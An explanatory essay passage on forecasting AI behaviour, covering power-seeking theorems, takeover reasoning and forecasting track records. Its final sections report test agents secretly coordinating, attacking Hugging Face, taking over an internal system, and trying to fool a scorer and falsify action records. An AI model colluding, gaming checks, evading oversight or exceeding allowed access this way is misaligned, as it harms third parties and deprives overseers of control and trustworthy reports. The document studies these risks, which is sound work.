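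No such measurement exists for a superintelligence. It would start with handicaps, since people own the computers it runs on, and its opponents would not have to follow any rules. Estimating its chances against humanity requires some idea of how large those handicaps are, how intelligent it is, and [what it wants].

### What undecidability leaves open

Some writers cite results from computer science to argue that nobody can predict what an AI will do. One such result is *Rice's theorem*, which implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever do a certain thing, such as print the word "attack".

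Suppose such a procedure existed. To find out whether a program, *P*, ever stops running, we could write a new program that runs *P* with its output hidden, then prints "attack" if *P* stops. Using the procedure to determine whether the new program ever prints "attack" would also determine whether *P* stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether every program stops.

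Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian, who conclude that there are fundamental limits on verifying "a particular piece of code" without running it. This goes too far, because the theorem is about methods that must work for all programs, and a particular program may be easy to check. For example, a program that prints "hello" and then stops will never print "attack". Engineers can also write programs in restricted ways that make them easier to check, and they can refuse to use any program whose safety their checker can't determine. They would reject some harmless programs, but they would not have to approve a harmful one.

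A real computer also has limited memory, so any program on it that receives no further input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, running the program long enough would show which, though that might take longer than the age of the universe. A large AI system is hard to predict in practice because of its size and the variety of situations it will meet, and Rice's theorem doesn't depend on either.

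Rough forecasts can also work where detailed ones fail, as with the weather. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. For some of these automata, running every step seems to be the quickest way to learn the exact state of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could still predict some of them by grouping cells into larger blocks and ignoring small-scale details.

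### Rational players who predict each other

A result from game theory is closer to the situation of people facing a hostile AI. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider two players, A and B, who each choose heads or tails every day. If the choices match, B gives A a prize, and if they differ, A gives B one. When the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probability. Each can then correctly predict the other's probabilities but not the other's next choice.

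Foster and Young then vary the prizes. A gets an ice cream if both choose heads and a milkshake if both choose tails. B gets a coke if A chooses heads and B chooses tails, and a bag of chips if A chooses tails and B chooses heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

Suppose A looks at B's past choices and predicts tails. A will then certainly choose tails too. If B also predicts well, she will expect this and choose heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

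But a strictly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose B thinks A has a 12.7% chance of choosing heads. If B chooses heads, she has a 12.7% chance of having to buy an ice cream and an 87.3% chance of getting chips. If she chooses tails, she has a 12.7% chance of getting a coke and an 87.3% chance of having to buy a milkshake. Her tastes can vary continuously, while the choices made so far allow her only a limited number of possible predictions, so the probability that she values the two options exactly equally is zero.

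That argument applies to players who consider only the current round. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players who plan ahead, in a broad class of two-player games where one side's gain is nearly the other's loss. The players are perfectly rational, the details of their payoffs are private, and they learn about each other only by watching each other's moves. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero.

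The difficulty arises because each player's prediction changes what she does, and her opponent can see what she does. It does not come from a difference in intelligence, since the theorem covers equally rational players. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find regularities. For example, if each player assumes that the other will keep choosing heads as often as before, and responds as well as she can, the long-run shares of heads and tails settle at predictable values.

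People trying to stop a hostile AI would be players in this sense, because it could watch how they prepared and change its plans. They could not rely on its past moves to predict its next one, even if it were no more intelligent than they are. That alone would not make them lose, since they could choose at random, like the guard who rolls dice. In the version with dollar prizes, a player who tosses a fair coin every day breaks even on average against any opponent who can't predict the coin.

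## What must be known to forecast where an AI will steer

A spectator who bets on a chess engine relies on knowing that the engine is trying to win, what rules both sides follow, and which pieces each side starts with. She bases her odds on the results of earlier games in which these three facts also held. Anyone making the same kind of forecast about an AI acting in the world has to ask how much of this they still know.

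### Goal, rules and resources

Suppose a spectator bets on a chess engine to win because of its high rating, but somebody has secretly set it to get itself checkmated. The engine is as skilled as ever and will usually reach its new goal, so she will usually lose her money. She could infer from its rating only that it tends to achieve its goal. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever destination it is steering towards. Forecasting a particular result also requires a claim about what that destination is.

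Programmers write a chess engine's goal into it. Developers of modern AI systems mostly reward behaviour they like during training, and the resulting goals may differ from the ones they intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two well-known cases. An agent rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad doubts that such simple systems tell us much about language models, which can easily explain what is wrong with both strategies. Even so, we have to find out what a modern AI system's goals are, whereas we know a chess engine's goal from the start.

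The rules that constrain an AI are only partly known. Physics excludes some strategies, but an AI would also be dealing with software, laws and people. The rules of chess fully specify how a bishop can move, but an intruder may well discover a flaw in a program that its programmers never noticed.

An AI's resources are easier to count, but it is hard to judge how much they matter. A company knows how many computers its AI runs on, unless the AI has broken into others. Nobody knows how much material disadvantage a given advantage in intelligence can overcome. In chess, it took many games in which one player started with fewer pieces to learn how much material an advantage in skill can offset. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might take over the stock market in a month, starting with $1,000, or defeat all the world's armies, given a machine for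 making proteins and a 72-hour head start. It offers these as illustrations, without a calculation.

### Options that people cannot see

An AI is *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if people cannot imagine or search through everything it might do there. Greater intelligence is the usual cause, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI less competent than people overall can also surprise them by searching among options they have trouble with. Even a tic-tac-toe program could surprise them if it were able to use its circuits as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

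Arbital's example of the strong form, in which the AI relies on facts that people lack, is a householder in the eleventh century who wants to cool his house. He would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but if he saw a sketch of an air conditioner, he would have no idea that it could work.

Facts that forecasters don't know can make an AI either more or less dangerous than it looks. Some give it extra options, which it can always ignore if they don't help. Others are obstacles, so an estimate that covers only the strategies people have thought of isn't necessarily a minimum. Suppose a visitor from our century promised a householder in the past an air conditioner. She would find that he had no electricity, compressor or refrigerant. He couldn't have foreseen her solution or why it would fail. His best evidence would be her record of keeping such promises in places like his.

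Not knowing the rules therefore makes a forecast less certain in both directions. It is a good reason to distrust anyone who sets a low limit on what an AI could achieve, but it is no reason to expect the AI to achieve any particular thing.

### Steps that serve many goals

We could predict part of an AI's behaviour without knowing its goal if most goals called for the same first steps. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that they do, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists the steps Bostrom named: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Anything useful for many different final goals is called a *convergent instrumental goal*.

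In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's only final goal is to calculate the digits of π. More computers would help it do this. Even with no hostility toward people, it would have reason to remove them, because they might switch it off and their bodies consist of matter it could use. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, we cannot count on an AI to care about people just because it is very intelligent.

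Some goals clearly give an AI no reason to hoard resources or invent new technology. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Doing either would only delay the milk. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making success more probable, more money promotes the delivery of milk only for an agent that might otherwise run short.

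Researchers have tried counting goals to find out whether such exceptions are rare. Suppose a robot can bring about any one of ten lasting outcomes, and switching it off leads to one of them. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the value it places on each outcome independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be its favourite. Shutdown has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to that favourite, so the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown 90% of the time. With a thousand outcomes, this rises to 99.9%.

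In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into theorems that do not require independent values. They start with any assignment of values to outcomes and consider every rearrangement of those values. If the robot likes shutdown best, swapping the value of shutdown with that of another outcome gives a robot that likes the other outcome best. In the example, nine-tenths of the rearrangements favour staying on, provided that all ten values differ. The general theorem guarantees only that when one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller one.

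They apply the result to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but ignoring its usual score. In the position they discuss, going left kills the player at once, and the game ends on a single "game over" screen. Every other direction leaves thousands of lasting patterns of play available. So most ways of valuing the game's situations favour staying alive, although few resemble the real score.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a situation as the average, across possible goals, of the value of the best result an agent could get from it. If each future's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a robot with one possible future has a power of ½. A robot that can choose between two futures has a power of ⅔, and one that can choose among nine has a power of 0.9.

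The action that leads to more power is not always the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of ¾ and another to ⅔, yet the first is better for only a third of goals. To see how this can happen, suppose a main road leads to three towns, while a side road leads to only two of them but gets there sooner. The main road keeps more towns within reach, but it is better only for a driver going to the third town.

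The theorems assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it acts optimally, which no real AI does in a complicated world. They also require the larger set of outcomes to contain a copy of the smaller. The result about shutdown further assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so it doesn't matter how long a good outcome takes to reach. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more generally, but they have not proved it. They only conjecture that such agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, which is the claim that matters most for forecasts of harm.

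### Where the 90% comes from

Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are random, but he gets much weaker results. He proves that in any single decision between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. In the robot example, the chance of avoiding shutdown would then be 50%.

Both figures are correct, but for different situations. If staying on led to one of the other nine outcomes at random, the robot would compare the value of shutdown with the average value of the nine, and each would be equally likely to be higher. The chance that the robot prefers to stay on rises to 90% only if it can later pick its favourite of the nine and reliably bring it about. If it could choose between only two, the chance would be 67%. The argument from convergent goals therefore depends on the ability denied in the first objection. An AI that could not steer events would have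 much less reason to stay on.

Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to choose actions that leave them more choices later, to keep their present desires, and to choose actions that leave less to chance. The last tendency can matter a lot. Suppose an agent's values follow a normal distribution, and it must choose among three actions. One has a certain result, and each of the others leads to one of four results with equal probability. The agent will choose the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%, because a single result is more likely to be very good than the average of four.

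These tendencies can conflict. Taking over a country might give an AI more choices later, but it would leave a great deal to chance. When a reader raised a case of this kind, Gallow replied in *Instrumental Convergence?* that he had no idea which tendency would be stronger. Philosophers also disagree about the second of his tendencies. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

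Another weakness of counting is that the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 91 states and there are nine outcomes outside it, the agent's favourite outcome lies outside only 9% of the time. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there.

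Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad choices. They can accept the conclusion, in which case there is an easy way to make an AI harmless. Or they can reply that all the dreams are much alike, so an intelligent agent would value them about equally. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states, which also undermines the argument that it will avoid shutdown.

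Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers an alternative that does not depend on counting states. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing, which has roughly the same effect on the world as being switched off, so it keeps that option and has others. If the agent cares only about the outside world, dividing shutdown into 91 dreams changes nothing, because they all affect the world in the same way.

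Tarsney proves that when one range of possibilities includes another, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger one. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and he also proves that no measure of power can rank all the options in a way that predicts which ones such agents will prefer. For example, with ten possible outcomes, one action might let an agent rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely, while another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with about 8% for each of the others.

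| The agent's values | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worthless, nine are worth 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1, nine are worthless | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a better chance of the best. So we need to know something about an agent's goals before we can say which action gives it the more useful kind of power.

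The difficulty disappears if an AI can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such power is attractive under almost any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more useful for predicting an AI with a good chance of dominating the world than one that has to coexist with many strong rivals. The prediction about goals then depends on a prediction about abilities, so someone who doubts that any AI could dominate the world has less reason to expect one to try.

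### From a tendency to a takeover

It can be useful to have something and still be irrational to pursue it. Gallow remarks that a billion dollars would help him reach his goals, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. For an AI considering a takeover, let *v* be the value of leaving things as they are, *s* the value of success and *q* the chance of success. If failure is worth 0, it should try only if

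*q* × *s* > *v*.

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. An AI that expects 0.1 from leaving things alone should act if its chance of success is above 10%, but one that expects 0.8 should act only if its chance is above 80%. To predict whether an AI will act, we would need to know how satisfied it is as well as how powerful it is, and we can't get either from the theorems about random goals.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will seek power, and that it will seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that money would help him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care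 at least a little about the people in them.

Thorstad argues that we have no reason to expect an AI's goals to be random. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up with them. Adding more crimes to the list, such as blackmail and murder, would produce many more criminal rearrangements without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, he argues, an AI that learned from a vast amount of human writing is not a random draw from all possible minds.

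Defenders can accept this and still worry. Turner and colleagues say that some rearrangements are more likely than others, because designers try to specify good rewards, but that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Training can also encourage it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that seeking power often leads to useful results, which trainers then reward. If trainers punish the power-seeking they notice, they may teach the system to do it more discreetly, which would make trained goals worse than random ones in one respect.

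Thorstad reports a conversation with GPT-4o as evidence that language models understand more than their literal instructions. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. This answers the older fear of a machine too literal-minded to grasp what people mean, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do when its task and principles conflict. Claude Mythos 5 also stated the right principle, that its attack would be wrong on the real internet, before it reasoned its way around that principle.

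Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, and he leaves open whether it will be hard to give them good ones. He thinks exact probabilities hardly matter at this stage, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to take precautions, but a poor basis for predicting that a takeover will happen. Anyone who put the chance at 50% would also have to defend that figure with evidence about training.

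Seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so willing to defer to the others that any one of them could choose the toppings. They all have absolute power over the pizza at the same time. Once they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person's power comes at the expense of another's. Whether an AI's power would threaten people therefore depends on how far its goals conflict with theirs. To judge that, we need to know what goals the AI actually has.

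### If the AI is unpredictable, is disaster unpredictable too?

Critics who hold the second objection point out that Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, and then predict that it will kill everyone. These critics argue that if its behaviour is unpredictable, nobody can predict disaster either.

Part of the answer is Vingean uncertainty, since it is consistent to be unsure of the moves and sure of the result. But that only gets us to a conditional forecast: if the AI is steering towards *X*, and is capable enough, then *X* will probably happen. Here *X* could be a cure for malaria. To forecast disaster without the "if", we also have to say how likely the various goals are:

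P(disaster) = P(dangerous goals) × P(disaster if the goals are dangerous) + P(other goals) × P(disaster if they are not).

Suppose two people agree that the probability of disaster is 80% if the AI has dangerous goals and 1% if it does not. One thinks dangerous goals have a probability of 50%, so her overall probability of disaster is about 40%. The other thinks they have a probability of 5%, so his is about 5%. They agree about how well a superintelligence would pursue its goals, so more argument on that point, such as comparisons with chess, would not bring their estimates closer together.

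Someone who refuses to put any probability on the goals can say only that the total probability of disaster is between 1% and 80%. That range is too wide to support confidence in either disaster or safety. So the objection works against anyone who moves straight from "it will get what it wants" to "we will all die", but not against someone who gives a separate reason to think dangerous goals are likely, although the critic can then attack that reason.

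The argument from convergent instrumental goals is that nearly every goal would lead a superintelligence to take what people need, so nearly every goal would be dangerous and it would hardly matter which one it had. The criticisms above show that no one has proved this for trained systems. Gallow concludes that assumptions about rationality, on their own, only weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, and that better estimates of the danger will require careful empirical work.

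Thorstad sets out the six claims in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's forecast: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) building systems with the intended goals will be much harder than building ones that merely look attractive to use; (4) some of the flawed systems will seek power over people; (5) this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that will be a catastrophe. Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, so we can multiply their probabilities. If each is 90%, the product is 53%, but if each is 60%, it is only about 5%. The product covers only this one route to disaster. Dividing the forecast into steps is useful because it shows where two forecasters disagree, even when neither can predict a single action that the AI would take.

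### Can people plan with an imperfect model too?

A critic can take the main reply to the first objection and turn it around:

1. An AI can plan against people with a model that is wrong about most details, if it is right about the ones that decide the outcome.
2. People can have an equally good model of the AI.
3. So people can forecast what the AI will achieve, and plan against it, as well as it can plan against them.

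Imperfect models do not inherently favour machines over people, so anyone who accepts line 1 but rejects line 2 has to explain the difference. People even have the advantage of being able to run the same AI thousands of times from the same starting point, which no AI can do with a person. An AI can learn from an enormous written record of human behaviour, but that record describes people who had never faced a superintelligence.

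Line 3 contains two conclusions, and one can be true without the other. A novice's model of Stockfish is good enough to predict that the novice will lose, but it doesn't help the novice win. If people could model an AI equally well, they might learn only that they were going to lose. The argument is therefore a better defence of forecasting than a reason to feel safe.

Speed is the most obvious thing that could upset the balance. Arbital warns of an AI that gains new abilities faster than people can learn about them and respond. People's mistakes about what the AI was doing could then grow between their responses, as the pinball's error grows between corrections. The AI's advantage would be greatest in software, where it could make many moves before anyone looked. It would be much smaller if its plan had to wait for a factory or a drug trial, because people would have time to catch up.

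The *chance to retry* can favour either side. An AI that can make many separate attempts needs only one to succeed, as with the 200 guards. But if it has a single plan with 20 steps, and people have a 10% chance of noticing each step in time to stop the plan, they have an 88% chance of stopping it overall. That figure assumes that the chances are independent, which they would not be if the AI had found one blind spot that hid every step.

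The chance to retry also affects how well people can forecast. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, repeats the warning that humanity will get only one chance at the hardest version of the problem but may get several at easier ones. If the first real conflict with a superintelligence were also the last, nobody could correct a forecast about it afterwards. People would have to base their forecast on results from weaker systems and hope the important features carried over.

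An opponent that adapts makes some forecasts much less reliable than others. If an AI learns that people expect it to come through a particular door, it can use another. Learning that they expect it to get into the building somehow gives it no reason to change its mind. Forecasts of the results an AI wants are therefore safer than forecasts of its methods or failures. An AI that learns where people expect it to fail can prepare for that. Its own plans have the same weakness, since people who discover what it expects of them can do something else.

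Arbital describes the extreme case of an agent that is *efficient* relative to humanity, meaning that it never makes a mistake people could predict and it anticipates any tactic a person has thought of. A plan that relied on such an agent overlooking something would be hopeless. But one reader of Arbital objected that many of the problems discussed there arise for AI systems that have not reached this level, and are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Such a system would still make predictable mistakes, and people could exploit them if they knew which tasks it was bad at. They could not assume that it would succeed, as they can with Stockfish, or that it would fail. They would have to measure its abilities one by one, and repeat the measurements whenever it changed.

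## How well AI behaviour has been predicted so far

Forecasts about AI systems now have a track record. Some are about what AI will be able to do by a certain date. Others are about how a particular model will respond to a particular input, or what AI agents will do when they can choose how to reach a goal. Skill at one kind of forecast doesn't guarantee skill at another. Someone may correctly expect next year's chess engine to be stronger without knowing which positions it will misplay.

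### What AI will be able to do

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025. Participants predicted the best score that any AI model would reach on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems, years earlier than the median expert expected. Under the rules for this question, the final result can't be lower than that, so the 2026 forecast was less than half of the true figure.

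That set had only 15 problems, as one reader of the survey pointed out. When the institute asked its question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the best of several models would do so more often, so luck may explain part of the gap. But the institute had already reported in a September 2025 paper that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three older tests, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

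The median also hides a lot of disagreement. The most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming problems by 2030.

Other forecasts have been much too optimistic. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million driverless taxis on the road the next year, but at the end of 2020 it had none. More recently, Naam's figures for OpenAI's internal tasks were lower than extrapolations of METR's time horizons would predict. So forecasters can underestimate test scores while other people overestimate how soon the same technology will work reliably in practice.

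None of these forecasts required knowing how a machine would solve a problem, so they don't conflict with Vinge's principle. They were wrong about how fast AI would progress. This matters for forecasts of harm, because people who relied on the median expert's estimate of how long they had to prepare for a new ability would sometimes have been years late.

### Which questions will a model get right?

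Someone who knows only that a model gets 80% of an exam's questions right can do no better than predict an 80% chance of success on each one. To improve on that, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, compared what each question requires with what each model can do.

Researchers wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, specialist knowledge or understanding what other people believe. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only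 2.

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict success from these ratings and from how hard the answer was to guess. The table shows how well each program distinguished successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Questions it got right | Prediction on familiar tasks | Prediction on new tasks | Prediction on new benchmarks |
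|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Babbage-002 is the weakest model in the table and has the lowest prediction scores, so stronger models are not always harder to predict. Predictions for o1 got much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks, though. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because their collection of questions was not varied enough to cover the many combinations of demands that a new question can make. It also had too few questions hard enough for o1. Learning where a model fails requires questions it gets wrong, and these are harder to find for a stronger model.

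A weak model can also learn to predict a stronger one. Zhou and colleagues trained a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to predict o1's successes from the text of the questions. It scored 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks. A cruder program that used average word meanings scored 0.81 on the familiar tasks but only 0.40 on the new benchmarks, which is worse than guessing. It had apparently learned patterns that did not hold on the new benchmarks, and its good results on familiar tasks would not have revealed this.

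Human intuition about difficulty can mislead too. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an example from Japanese quizzes, where AI systems can answer over 90% of questions correctly and easily beat people. On one question, 67% of people correctly answered "lantern", but GPT-4o often answered "torch". *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before it writes anything can be used to estimate whether it will solve a mathematics or programming problem. This activity encodes a measure of difficulty that differs systematically from how difficult people find the problems. A forecaster who uses it may therefore do better than one who judges by how hard a question looks.

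Asking a model to predict its own success helps only a little. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models from three families to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. All were overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

### Predicting one model from another

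The behaviour of similar models is often the best guide to how a model will behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examined how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, and how this rate varies by exam subject. When asked, one model estimated its own rate at 0% in every subject. When the researchers showed it the exact questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its actual behaviour. The average behaviour of other models had a correlation of 0.37 with that behaviour.

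The match can be much closer within a model family. *CritICL* (2026) ranked the kinds of mistake that models make by frequency. Within the Qwen family, the combined ranking for several weaker models had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking for a stronger model. The equivalent correlation was 0.88 within the Llama family. Correlations were much lower between families.

Predicting what new training will do to a model is harder. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5 predicted how training a model to show one tendency would change its other tendencies. Its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the results. When the researchers told it to assume that tendencies go together as they do in human psychology, the correlation was 0.32. The researchers made better predictions by training a different model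 in the same way and seeing what changed.

So people can learn a good deal about a new system if they have already measured one much like it, which is a reason to develop AI in small steps. If a superintelligence differed only slightly from a thoroughly tested system, people would have some basis for predicting its mistakes and tendencies. They would have less to go on if it came from a new method or a sudden jump in ability, much like someone using Llama's mistakes to predict Qwen's.

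### Failures too rare to appear in a test

For some kinds of behaviour, even one case is too many. If a model gives dangerous instructions in reply to one query in 100,000, a test with 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the problem, but a million queries from the public will produce about ten dangerous replies.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. A model's replies vary, so the same query may produce a harmless answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated, for every query, the probability of a harmful answer. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest one tends to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If *p*(*n*) is the probability for the worst of *n* queries, then for large *n*

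−log *p*(*n*) ≈ *C* / *n*^*k*,

where the researchers estimate *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. The developer would probably see no harmful answers in the test, but could still predict that a release handling 100,000 queries would include one that produces a harmful answer a tenth of the time.

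Jones and colleagues used small sets of queries to forecast the risk from much larger sets. They tested four of Anthropic's models with automatically written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

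The same approach worked for some other behaviour, including power-seeking actions. But it assumes that queries after release will be like those in the test, and that attackers won't adapt to what they learn. Someone also has to decide beforehand what behaviour to look for, and some of the most important behaviour in July 2026 was of a kind nobody had thought to measure.

### The attack on Hugging Face

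That month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet, and to retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

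Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the hack while it was happening. OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and connected the two the next day.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how an automatic scorer worked, although it would be natural to guess that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. METR found that within hours of making contact, they had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They didn't submit these answers, because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, and they put most of their joint effort into finding ways to fool it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never included such a check, so the agents could have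 cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

OpenAI's report emphasises the search for solutions more. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that learning about the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave, but that some were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for access that other agents could share. He adds that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, although some worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions.

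Which agents got involved depended heavily on how hard their tasks were. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join in when they had longer to work. In later tests, OpenAI found that the same kind of behaviour could be over a hundred times rarer when the models ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

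METR's account warrants some caution. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that any removals important to the conclusions are disclosed in the report. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also inferred the agents' aims largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down, which may leave out some of what led to their actions.

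### What people had and had not foreseen

Researchers had long expected AIs to find unintended ways to get good scores. OpenAI calls this *reward hacking* and says it was studying the problem a decade ago. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander argues that the attack is a textbook case of what to expect when companies train AI to succeed at tasks.

METR gave a more specific warning in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin operating without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't yet make such an operation hard to shut down, and that this would change substantially within months. The July incident didn't quite match the warning because OpenAI had started the agents itself, but METR had identified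 the right kind of danger a few months in advance. The quality of the forecast is hard to judge because METR wrote "plausibly" and gave no probability in the report's summary.

OpenAI also had direct evidence, because people there had seen milder behaviour of the same kind a few weeks before the attack. This was the best basis for a forecast. In May, agents in training had begun leaving messages for each other in the same way, and by late May some had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the test that would later lead to the attack, but the team on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents had taken over an internal system the day before, but OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, after the system had stopped working. It then closed the routes they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The new attack began to develop the next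 day, by a different route. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not realized how important the messages were.

But even experts did not foresee the details. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, another of METR's investigators, lists five things she got wrong. She already knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so she only had to guess how and why. She had expected a handful of agents, or perhaps one agent with helpers, and assumed they wanted the answers. She thought reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be a misunderstanding. She was also surprised that agents would risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and that they would go to such lengths to falsify records.

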